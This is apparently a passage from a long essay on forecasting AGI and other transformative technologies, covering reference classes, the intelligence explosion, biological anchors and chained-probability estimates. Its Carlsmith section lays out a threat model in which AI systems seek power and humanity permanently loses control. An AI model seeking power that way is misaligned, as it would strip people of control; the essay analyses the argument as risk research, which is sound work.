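Davidson estimated f from the record of four reference classes of other projects. Mathematical conjectures had the best data, with an unsolved one having about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. But he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI and gave this class the least weight. Developments that transformed work and society suggested a chance below 1 in 130, assuming there had been two. Technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 suggested a chance below 1 in 100.

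He thought the most relevant class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Since his examples came from fields that succeeded, he had to guess how far to discount them, and his estimates for this class alone ran from 1/300 to 1/50, with a lower limit of 1/3000. AGI belongs to all four classes, or at least resembles their members, and each class leads to a different estimate.

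An event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which Hájek (2007) describes in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. For example, a woman of 50 who smokes and runs marathons belongs to two groups with different risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that 6% of smokers her age have a heart attack within ten years and 1% of runners do. An insurer could look for smokers who run marathons, but its records may contain only a dozen. If the insurer keeps adding details, the class eventually contains only her.

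Many philosophers regard the reference class problem as fatal to frequentism, the view that a probability is simply a rate in some class of cases. Hájek argues that other views face it too, including the subjectivist view that a probability is a person's degree of confidence. Subjectivists can avoid the problem by allowing any degrees of confidence that are consistent with one another, but he objects that it is then unclear why anyone should be guided by them. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise argues that calling a probability a degree of confidence leaves open the hard question of which facts should constrain it.

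The ideal reference class could not be divided into groups with different rates. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* points out that no finite amount of data is enough to find such a class, or even to confirm that a given class qualifies. The paper offers more hope to people who make many predictions at once. An insurer with a million customers can check whether its forecasts for smokers, runners and other groups are right on average, and correct them if they aren't. A forecaster of AGI has only one case and can't check the forecast until it is too late for the result to be useful.

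### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about which reference classes, if any, AI belongs to. Hanson starts with the history of growth, which he divides into periods with roughly steady doubling times, separated by sudden jumps to a faster rate. Yudkowsky's post *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, which criticises this approach, gives Hanson's figures. The number of doublings in the last column follows from the dates.

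| What was growing | Start | Doubling time | Doublings before the next jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 16 |
| Population of human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 9 |
| Farming societies | 4700 BC | 860 years | 7 or 8 |
| Industrial economy | about 1730 | 58 years at first, now about 15 | not yet known |

The industrial economy has doubled somewhere between 5 and 20 times, depending on how quickly its doubling time fell, so another jump would fit the pattern. The past jumps in the table sped up growth by factors of about 150, 270 and 57. A jump of similar size would cut a doubling time of 15 years to between 3 and 14 weeks. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson's own extrapolation was one to two weeks.

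A LessWrong user called taw put the same expectation in a very different class, beliefs in the coming of a new world, "be it good or evil". By taw's count, none of these beliefs had ever come true. Under Laplace's rule, a hundred failed prophecies would still leave the next one a chance of about 1%. The count also depends on which beliefs are included. A list that included Szilard, who in 1933 foresaw a weapon unlike any before it, would have at least one success.

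Hanson has drawn on more than one class. In 1998, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he used economic growth since 10,000 BC to suggest that growth would switch to a much faster mode in about a century and a half. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that he also thought AI was probably at least a century away, partly because the AI boom of the time looked no different from earlier ones. These views are compatible, because growth can jump abruptly after a long wait, but a reader who knew only about the AI booms would expect a very different future from one who knew only about the jumps in growth.

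Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". To show how easy it is to play, he proposes his own class, deep changes in how complex things come to be designed. Earlier examples are the origin of life and the appearance of human designers, and they suggest that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will look foolish. He adds that whatever happens, one of the classes will seem right afterwards. If one AI rapidly improves itself and outstrips everyone, people will say it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will compare it to the start of farming, and if nothing happens, to failed prophecies.

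Yudkowsky's underlying objection is that the experiments on the outside view tested cases that closely resembled past ones. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished similar work. Their past tasks resembled the new one as closely as they resembled each other. Yudkowsky accepts that such students should use their record and ignore their plans, but he denies that this result supports comparing self-improving AI to agriculture.

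Yudkowsky had made the same point to Hanson on a mailing list some years before that post. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) held that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from a single source, and that the arrival of AI has none. Hanson replied that looser comparisons can still be useful. He proposed collecting predictions of events that the predictor had called unprecedented, and checking how many came true and how soon. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what that class would show when he chose it. He asked why they shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N.

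Hanson argues for the outside view because he thinks people keep using inside views even after being warned. He thinks they do so because detailed reasoning lets them show off what they know, and that they excuse it by calling their own case exceptional, as enthusiasts did with the dot-com economy. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, he also denied that he wanted to end the discussion. He sees the two views as ends of a continuum, where people move towards the inside end as they rely less on surface features that have proved useful many times and more on long chains of inference and concepts with less of a track record. He thinks Yudkowsky should examine the track record of concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

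Yudkowsky is right that the evidence from homework and similar tasks does not extend to Hanson's table. *The Outside View isn’t magic* helps to explain why. Students' forecasts are consistently too optimistic, and experience rarely cures this, so their past results are a good correction. Nobody has shown a comparable bias in reasoning about jumps in economic growth, so nobody knows which way to correct it. But the alternative isn't strong just because a comparison class is weak evidence. Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes and accepts that this yields only "weak, vague predictions", whereas Hanson's table at least gives a number that could turn out wrong.

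### The quarrel over the name

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo argues that people should stop using the term "outside view". He quotes someone who said that any attempt to understand AGI takeoff must rely on the outside view, because nobody has ever seen AGI take off. He thinks this is backwards, since past cases are most useful when there are many of them. He found people using the term to mean deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and adjusting an estimate by a guessed amount to offset a suspected bias. By his rough estimate, only 20% of uses involved a reference class.

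The researcher Ben Garfinkel replied that he had rarely seen the term "outside view" cause confusion. He thinks it describes a recognisable kind of reasoning that relies on statistics or similar cases instead of a causal model. He suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" to remind people that there are others. He also worried that people who gave up poor outside views would replace them with worse inside views. He noted that participants in Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments can choose among many reference classes for any question, yet this freedom does not seem to have ruined their forecasts.

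Garfinkel's best example is an argument, popular in the years before the exchange, that AI had recently reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers reached an insect's processing power, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computers. But the roboticist Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom had each said decades earlier that machines had already reached the insect level, and Bostrom had dated it to the 1970s. Such impressions are evidently easy to form and hard to verify. The reference class of earlier claims, whether or not we call it an outside view, gives a reason to doubt one of the premises of the argument about mechanisms rather than competing with that argument.

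### Reasons for preferring one class to another

Yudkowsky's barrel example suggests testing whether the new case differs from the members of the class no more than they differ from each other. The students' essays pass this test easily. Hanson's jumps are harder to judge because they are so unlike one another. Even the quantity in his table changes, from brain size to population to the economy. To apply the test, a forecaster must also know which differences matter, and that takes some knowledge of causes. The subject of an essay probably has little effect on when a student finishes it, but whether an economy runs on human labour might have a large effect on how fast it can grow.

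A larger class of comparison cases gives a more stable base rate if the cases are independent. The three jumps in growth are not independent, since farming needed humans and industry could hardly have developed without farming. They therefore provide less evidence for a forecast than three independent jumps would.

The list of comparison cases should also include failures. Davidson's 11 technologies are all successes, and Hanson's table has no row for a jump that might have happened but didn't. A forecaster filling these gaps has to assume that failed projects left about as many traces as successful ones, which is doubtful for the distant past.

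Choosing a reference class before looking up its base rate would prevent some of the back-and-forth over which class to use, but it only works if the forecaster doesn't already know the answer. For famous cases such as the industrial revolution, whose outcome everybody knows, she can instead list every class she considered and report the full range of results. Readers then have to trust that she did not leave out the classes she disliked.

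A long record of failure can weaken reference classes that imply quick success, but it does little to distinguish between classes that imply a long wait. Davidson gave equal initial weight to first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, then adjusted the weights for 64 years without AGI. The weight on 1/10 fell from a third to about 7%, because anyone who believed it should have expected AGI long ago. But when he compared 1/1000 with 1/10,000, the weights moved only from 50% each to 49% and 51%.

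Davidson also checked what his method would imply for other inventions. Suppose research fields are trying to build ten transformative technologies, each with a first-year chance of 1/100. Together the fields should produce, on average, almost one of these technologies in the first decade. Davidson expected fewer than half that many, so he took 1/100 as an upper limit. The check is only as reliable as his estimate of the total, which he had to make without a long record of transformative technologies.

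He used all four classes and combined them informally, by how relevant he thought each was to the difficulty of building AGI. He warned that the arguments were fairly weak and that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. After 70 years of failure, 1/300 gives a ten-year chance of 2.6%, and changing it by up to a factor of three in either direction gives a range of 1% to 6%.

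## Arguing from conditions and mechanisms

Davidson's figures suit a forecaster who knows nothing about how AI works. Using such knowledge in a forecast requires a conditional argument.

Such an argument often depends on more than one condition. Szilard's chain reaction required a suitable element, and enough of it in one place for most neutrons to hit another nucleus before they escaped. He also had to assume that nothing would block the process, for example that impurities would not absorb the neutrons and that someone would pay for the material. Writers often leave this assumption unstated. Some also give a date, though Szilard did not in 1933.

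### What physics permits and what people build

In these arguments, "possible" can mean that a machine is consistent with physics, that engineers know how to build it, or that someone will pay for it. A machine can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next. Engineers had a supersonic airliner flying by 1969, but no airline has carried passengers on one since Concorde retired in 2003.

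Calculations from known laws can show that a machine is physically possible. Showing that engineers could build it takes a prototype, or at least a series of steps that people could attempt with existing tools. Whether anyone will build it depends on money, rivalry and law. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, a critic of if-then reasoning about future technology, has urged scientists to distinguish publicly between what is physically possible and what is technically feasible, as the physicist Richard Jones reports in *Against nanoethics*.

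Some writers treat the last step as the easy one. According to Fisher and Severini, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge said in 1983 that nobody could yet predict the technical route to superhuman machines and that the route was not important. Ten years later he added competition as a mechanism. He expected people to do whatever it took to build such a machine first, because whoever did would gain so much. Competition can explain why people try to build the machine, but it cannot make the machine feasible.

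### The intelligence explosion

The best-known conditional argument about AI comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and slightly more to build a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

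*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its usual form. A machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both.

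Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split Good's argument into premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false:

1. Within centuries there will be human-level AI, at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is human-level AI, then within decades there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, then within decades there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

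Chalmers attaches the words "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban, or a lack of interest would count. He keeps the definition narrow because if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence, the argument would conclude only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

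### Can people build human-level AI?

Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The physicist Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes, since his argument doesn't require AI to run on an ordinary computer.

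Searle objects that a simulated brain might lack real understanding. Chalmers sets this aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, because a machine that acted with superhuman intelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He concedes that his argument could fail if a non-physical mind influences the brain, but he sees little evidence for that.

Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom object that intelligence might evolve on only a handful of planets, yet everyone who asks how hard it was to evolve would still live on one of them. Human existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. In a reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers accepted enough of this objection to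 give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

A successful reply to Penrose or Searle would show only that people could build human-level AI at some point. To reach his estimate of "within centuries", Chalmers allowed the rest of this century for simulating brain cells and their connections, a second century for any remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these estimates "seat-of-the-pants".

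### Can people improve on it?

The step to greater-than-human AI depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programs and learning algorithms are usually extendible, but biological reproduction, the current method of creating human-level intelligence, is not.

Simulating a brain isn't clearly extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. So the method that best supports Chalmers's first premise offers little direct support for the second. Chalmers replies that engineers could run simulated brains faster, modify them and experiment on them, and would probably learn enough to find an extendible method.

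An opponent might also say that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that they can create intelligence only up to their own level. Chalmers cannot rule this out, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit.

### Does a better designer build a proportionately better successor?

The step to far-greater-than-human AI rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after n generations intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1^n, which passes 100 at the 49th generation.

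If the gains shrink, the result can be very different. Suppose they halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Then the total after any number of generations is less than

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

and the explosion ends about 21% above where it began. Slower shrinkage can be nearly as bad. If the gain in generation n is 10% divided by n, intelligence grows without limit, but it takes about 6 × 10^19 generations to reach a factor of 100. Someone can therefore accept that each AI designs a better one and still reject the conclusion.

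Chalmers defends proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a relatively small difference in their ability to design things determined whether they could design a computer or nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It is also unclear that the difference was small, or that it was a difference in intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

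Thorstad adds evidence that returns to research usually diminish. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

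The semiconductor figures also support Chalmers's argument. Moore's law held throughout those years because companies put far more money and labour into research, and AI that people can copy might supply that labour much faster. Chalmers similarly argues that a system that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in five years would be far beyond any human organisation, even if it were no cleverer than those scientists.

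But more labour does not help with steps that cannot be hurried. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. New AI hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient at once.

A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley suggested a parody that tests the logic of Good's argument. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including training teachers. She could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, yet few people expect one. Chalmers suspects that the limits of the human brain would soon reduce each teacher's gains, and that designing AI might not face the same limits. The parody shows that Good's argument depends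 on facts about AI design, not just on its form.

Another criticism is that intelligence is not a single measurable thing. Chalmers's argument requires only some ability, perhaps programming, that lets a system build successors with proportionately more of the same ability. Other skills would then improve only if they were correlated with that ability. An explosion in programming ability might greatly improve science but do little for diplomacy.

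Chalmers thought the success of his argument might depend largely on proportionality, and was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it. Researchers have since begun to measure whether AI speeds up its own development, which is directly relevant to proportionality.

Even if all three premises hold, defeaters could still prevent superintelligence. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are a lack of motivation or a deliberate decision to stop. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Prinz (2013) points out that the probability of superintelligence depends on the probability of defeaters. Chalmers doesn't estimate the latter, so his argument does not yield a forecast on its own.

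### From a mechanism to a date

Other writers have been bolder than Chalmers about dates. He reports that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and that Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the explosion would come by 2021. Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the researchers experience them. Once AI systems do the research, each doubling makes the researchers themselves twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long:

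2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On this model, speed becomes infinite four years after AI reaches human level. Physical limits would prevent this, and Yudkowsky later abandoned the estimate. The model took its two-year doubling from the record of human engineers and assumed that the same amount of work would always produce the next doubling.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a much more detailed attempt, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Her starting condition was that developers could train a transformative AI model if they had enough computation, and she used biology to estimate how much they would need. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years or so, which is about 10^24 operations if the brain performs about 10^15 a second. Her highest was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution,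 about 10^41 operations. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, which were based on how much training an artificial neural network comparable to the brain would need.

She then projected three trends: the falling price of computation, the growing budgets of the largest AI projects, and improvements in algorithms that reduce the computation a task requires. For any year, the model gives the probability that developers can afford the computation they need. If the requirement is G times what they can afford today, and the gap closes by g doublings a year, the wait is

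log₂(G) / g years

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. If better algorithms halve the computation required equally fast and budgets double every two years, the combined growth rate g is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5, or 1.3 doublings a year. At that rate, a millionfold gap between the computation developers can buy and the computation required closes in about 15 years. If budgets stop growing, g falls to 0.8 and the gap takes 25 years to close. Underestimating the requirement by a factor of ten adds less than three years at the faster rate. But Cotra's lowest and highest anchors for the requirement differ by a factor of 10^17, which amounts to 43 years even at that rate.

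Her 2020 distribution had a median of about 2050 and gave roughly a 15% chance by 2036. Two years later she moved her median to 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, used her framework with some different inputs and got a median in the mid-2030s. These dates are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how far a forecast can move while its mechanism stays the same.

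Yudkowsky objected that we can infer little from the brain's use of computation about how much a differently designed machine would need. Ten years before Cotra's report, Chalmers had argued that the main obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms, so extending hardware trends was a poor guide. Cotra did allow for better algorithms, but she assumed they would improve steadily, which might miss a sudden discovery or a long period without one. Her method is usually classed as an argument from mechanism, but its dates depend on three extrapolated trends, so they have all the uncertainty of extrapolation.

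### Szilard and Rutherford

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association that people who expected useful power from atoms were talking "moonshine". Accounts of his wording differ. In one, he spoke only of the means and knowledge then available, and he was right about those. In another, he also thought it unlikely that anyone would ever control atomic energy on a commercial scale.

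Rutherford's experience gave him good reason to be pessimistic. His laboratory split atoms by firing protons at them. Protons and nuclei both carry a positive charge and repel each other, so most of the protons split nothing, and the beam used far more energy than the reactions released. After reading about the speech in a newspaper, Szilard realized that neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, would avoid this repulsion because they have no charge. If each reaction also released the neutrons for the next, the reactions could continue without a beam.

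Szilard knew of no material that would sustain a chain reaction. He suspected that beryllium might, partly because of a published mass for helium that was wrong. In the patent he filed in 1934, he proposed a chain that passed back and forth between beryllium and carbon, carried partly by a heavier kind of neutron that nobody had observed. He worked out much of the design of a reactor without knowing what its fuel would be. Physicists who dismissed the scheme then were not unreasonable, because he had not found the essential material and some of his guesses about it were wrong.

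Szilard did not yet know about fission. He had imagined nuclei releasing a neutron or two, not breaking into two large pieces as uranium can. In December 1938, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Otto Hahn submitted proof that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. When Szilard heard the news, he saw at once that the pieces would have more neutrons than they could hold, because heavy nuclei contain more neutrons per proton than lighter ones do.

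Even then, nobody had measured how many neutrons came out. When the physicist Isidor Rabi told Enrico Fermi about Szilard's idea in early 1939, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he said the release of neutrons was a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. Within weeks, experiments by several groups, including Szilard's and Fermi's, found that uranium did release neutrons, and physicists could now measure a number they had previously had to guess.

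### Drexler's molecular factories

In the 1980s, the American engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could build almost anything by putting molecules exactly where they wanted them. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, a 2007 article in The New Atlantis, describes his and others' hopes for factories the size of a microwave oven that would turn raw materials into laptops, and for tiny machines that would repair damaged cells. In Drexler's mechanism, small machines would build copies of themselves, so their number could double repeatedly, like Szilard's neutrons.

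Drexler pointed out that every living cell already contains molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which assembles proteins by following genetic instructions. He also made detailed calculations for machines with stiff, diamond-like parts and argued that they would obey the known laws of physics.

The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that such machines could never work. He said a machine controlling a chemical reaction would need to hold many atoms at once, and its "fingers" would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes control reactions without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and make the materials of living things, so they offer no way to build a laptop.

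The ribosome shows that molecular machines can assemble molecules, but not that stiff, dry machines could make a wide range of products. Drexler supported that broader claim with calculations but had no working example.

Jones objected mainly on engineering grounds. At the scale of a few nanometres, heat constantly shakes every part, surfaces stick together, and water is as hard to move through as treacle. Living cells work because they use these conditions, with soft parts that change shape as they are jostled, while Drexler's stiff parts would have to resist them. Jones also doubted that small pieces of diamond would keep their intended shapes, since the atoms at the surface might rearrange themselves, and he asked how anyone would get from existing tools to the first machine. Drexler answered that stiff materials in a near-perfect vacuum would limit the shaking and keep stray molecules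 away. Jones argued that the obstacles were much greater than Drexler's supporters thought, though he did not claim that physics forbade such machines.

Few people tried to settle the matter by experiment, though in 2006 the National Research Council called for experiments to demonstrate what Drexler's kind of nanotechnology could do. By 2007, The New Atlantis reports, the American government was spending about $1.4 billion a year on nanotechnology, mostly on new materials and none of it on Drexler's kind. A small group studied his kind through analysis and computer models.

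Researchers have since made progress on some of the parts. They can move single atoms with the tip of a microscope and fold DNA into chosen shapes, and the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three designers of molecular machines. But four decades after Drexler first described a general-purpose molecular factory, nobody has built one, and nobody has built an artificial molecular machine that can copy itself from simple raw materials. Drexler may still be right about the physics, but anyone who took physical possibility as a sign that the technology would arrive soon would have been badly wrong about the timing.

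### What separated the two arguments

Szilard was uncertain mainly about how many neutrons a nucleus releases for each one it absorbs. He could have tested all 92 known elements one by one, and thought £2,000 would pay for it. Drexler's argument could not be tested this way, because a failed experiment would rule out only one design and a successful one would leave many other parts to invent.

The route from the test to the result was also clearer for the chain reaction than for Drexler's first machine. Once physicists knew that uranium released enough neutrons, they still faced years of difficult work, but they could do it with large amounts of uranium and graphite. Building Drexler's machine would require extremely precise tools, and the most obvious source of those tools was a similar machine.

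Funding and motives also differed. Fission became known in the year the Second World War began, and governments feared that an enemy would build a bomb first. Research on nanomaterials offered useful products much sooner than work on molecular factories did, so funders had good reason to support it instead. It is hard to say how much of the lack of progress toward Drexler's molecular factories was due to physical obstacles and how much to a lack of effort.

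These differences are easy to find now that the outcomes are known. In 1937 Szilard's idea looked much like Drexler's, with a plausible mechanism, a missing component, several mistaken details and hardly any supporters. Szilard also had some luck, because his argument would have been just as well constructed if uranium had released too few neutrons. Two cases chosen for their contrasting outcomes cannot show that arguments with a cheap, decisive test usually succeed. Finding that out would take a long list of conditional arguments, recorded before anyone knew their outcomes and including the many since forgotten.

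## How likely is the "if"? Dropped conditions and multiplied ones

Szilard and Drexler each described a mechanism without knowing how likely its conditions were to hold. Anyone who wants a forecast from such an argument has to estimate that probability. Some writers skip the estimate and assume the condition has been met. Others divide the condition into many smaller ones and multiply their probabilities, which can produce a misleadingly low estimate.

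### Forgetting the "if"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticises a habit in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement that he calls "foreshortening the conditional". A sentence opens with something that might one day be possible and ends with a consequence that people must deal with now. By the second half, an improbable future is presented as inevitable.

His clearest example concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people ever learn to stop ageing, they will have to ask whether withholding the treatment is murder. The foreshortened version drops the "if" and treats anyone who doubts that research can achieve this within a relevant period as already complicit in murder. But nobody can withhold a treatment that doesn't exist. Someone who argues this way mistakes a high P(B|A), the chance of the result given the condition, for a high P(B).

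A trend can also hide the condition. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, the devices might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. That extrapolation assumes a doubling every 11 months, based on two data points. The minutes did not claim that the trend would continue, but Nordmann thinks readers used to Moore's law would take it for granted. He also doubts that spelling by concentration is an early stage of communicating thoughts directly, and if it is not, there was no trend to extend.

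Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. Before anyone discussed the ethics of life in a flooded Netherlands, people asked whether the warming was real, whether it would continue, and what might slow it down. He wants people to take up questions about new technologies in the same order. He regards ethical concern as a scarce resource and objects to directing it at remote prospects, such as the abundance that molecular manufacturing might bring, while existing technologies need attention.

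Other philosophers disagreed in the same journal. A 2008 reply argued that a severe enough outcome can deserve preparation even when it is very unlikely. If a disaster would do a thousand times as much harm as a problem that is certain to occur, then even at a 1% chance its expected harm is ten times as great. The reply also argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. A 2010 article defended early work on uncertain technologies as exploration, provided that philosophers also examine how much anyone knows about the futures they discuss.

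The 2008 reply is a good answer to Nordmann's advice about where to direct attention, but it doesn't justify dropping the "if", because its calculation depends on the 1% chance. If the chance is really one in a million, the expected harm falls to a thousandth of that of the certain problem, and the certain problem takes priority. Nordmann's logical point therefore still holds, but his judgment about which prospects are too remote now looks weaker. One of his examples of premature concern was the legal responsibility of increasingly autonomous machines. AI models now complete software tasks that take people many hours, so lawyers have good reason to think about that question.

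### Multiplying the conditions

When a result depends on several conditions, the chain rule gives the probability that they all hold. For three conditions it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Each factor after the first is the probability of a condition given that the earlier ones hold. If the conditions are all independent, P(B|A) equals P(B), and the joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities.

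Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the rule to the fear that people will lose control of advanced AI. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises about the world by 2070:

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power works, and beats the best people at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
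| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

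Carlsmith put the fourth premise at 65%, even though he expected early, smaller accidents to prompt a response and companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. His estimate is that high because it is conditional on dangerous systems being both tempting and much easier to build than safe ones.

He described the numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also let a rough base rate affect his estimates, since he felt that visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong. And he worried that he might be too concerned about the problem because most of his friends and colleagues had chosen to work on it.

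In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He gave no reason in the note announcing this, but small changes to the individual probabilities are enough to double their product. If the first five rise to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, none by more than 12 points, the product is 10.4%.

Elsewhere Carlsmith notes that someone who gives an event a 5% probability should think there is at most a 50% chance that they will later give it 10%. If the chance were higher, the average of their expected future estimates would exceed 5%, so their current estimate should already be higher. A single doubling is therefore no sign that the first estimate was careless.

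### Why divide an argument at all?

Listing the conditions is a remedy for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. They can't be more probable, because whenever both happen, the one also happens. Kahneman and Tversky found the fallacy among professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations, and gave a higher figure. The invasion was an extra condition, but it made the story easier to believe because it gave a reason for the break.

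Accounts of transformative technology are prone to the same mistake because they usually explain how one step leads to the next. Estimating a probability for each step makes the unlikely ones harder to overlook.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, took this much further than Carlsmith. They asked whether machines in wide use by 2043 will do almost all valuable work as cheaply as people, and they divided the question into ten steps. The first five cover the technology: suitable algorithms (60%), faster learning than a human's (40%), a running cost under $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work (16%), good cheap robots (60%), and enough chips and electricity (46%). The other five are avoiding too long a delay from regulation (70%), caution prompted by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and economic depression (95%). Multiplying the ten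 probabilities gives 0.4%.

The length of the list makes a low answer likely. The probabilities of ten steps must average about 79% to multiply to 10%, and about 93% to multiply to 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this, but they defend the list by saying that they kept the steps general enough for many different designs to satisfy them and tried to make each estimate conditional on the earlier ones. For example, they assumed that a world close to this goal would build chip factories much faster than today's world does.

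Ruling out every disruption raises the total only to 1.1%. Assuming that chips and electricity will also be sufficient raises it to 2.3%. Anyone who finds the answer far too low must therefore disagree about the first four steps, and the 16% is the obvious place to start. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based it partly on an estimate that the brain performs between 10^20 and 10^21 operations a second, which would make present computers about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. Cotra's lowest anchor assumed about 10^15, which would mean that the gap between computers and brains had already closed.

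Carlsmith's first premise covers much of the same ground as the first few of these ten steps, and he gave it 65%. He allowed 27 more years and did not require robots, low cost or wide use, so both forecasts can be right. But he made one judgment where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made several, and that may explain part of the difference.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks long chains of conditions reliably mislead, and he calls this problem the multiple stage fallacy. His example, recounted in *multiple stage fallacy*, is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, such as heightened scrutiny and the first contests in Iowa and New Hampshire. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so a 2% chance overall.

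By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Yudkowsky pointed out, in text that *the multiple stage fallacy* reproduces, that Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put his chance at 74%.

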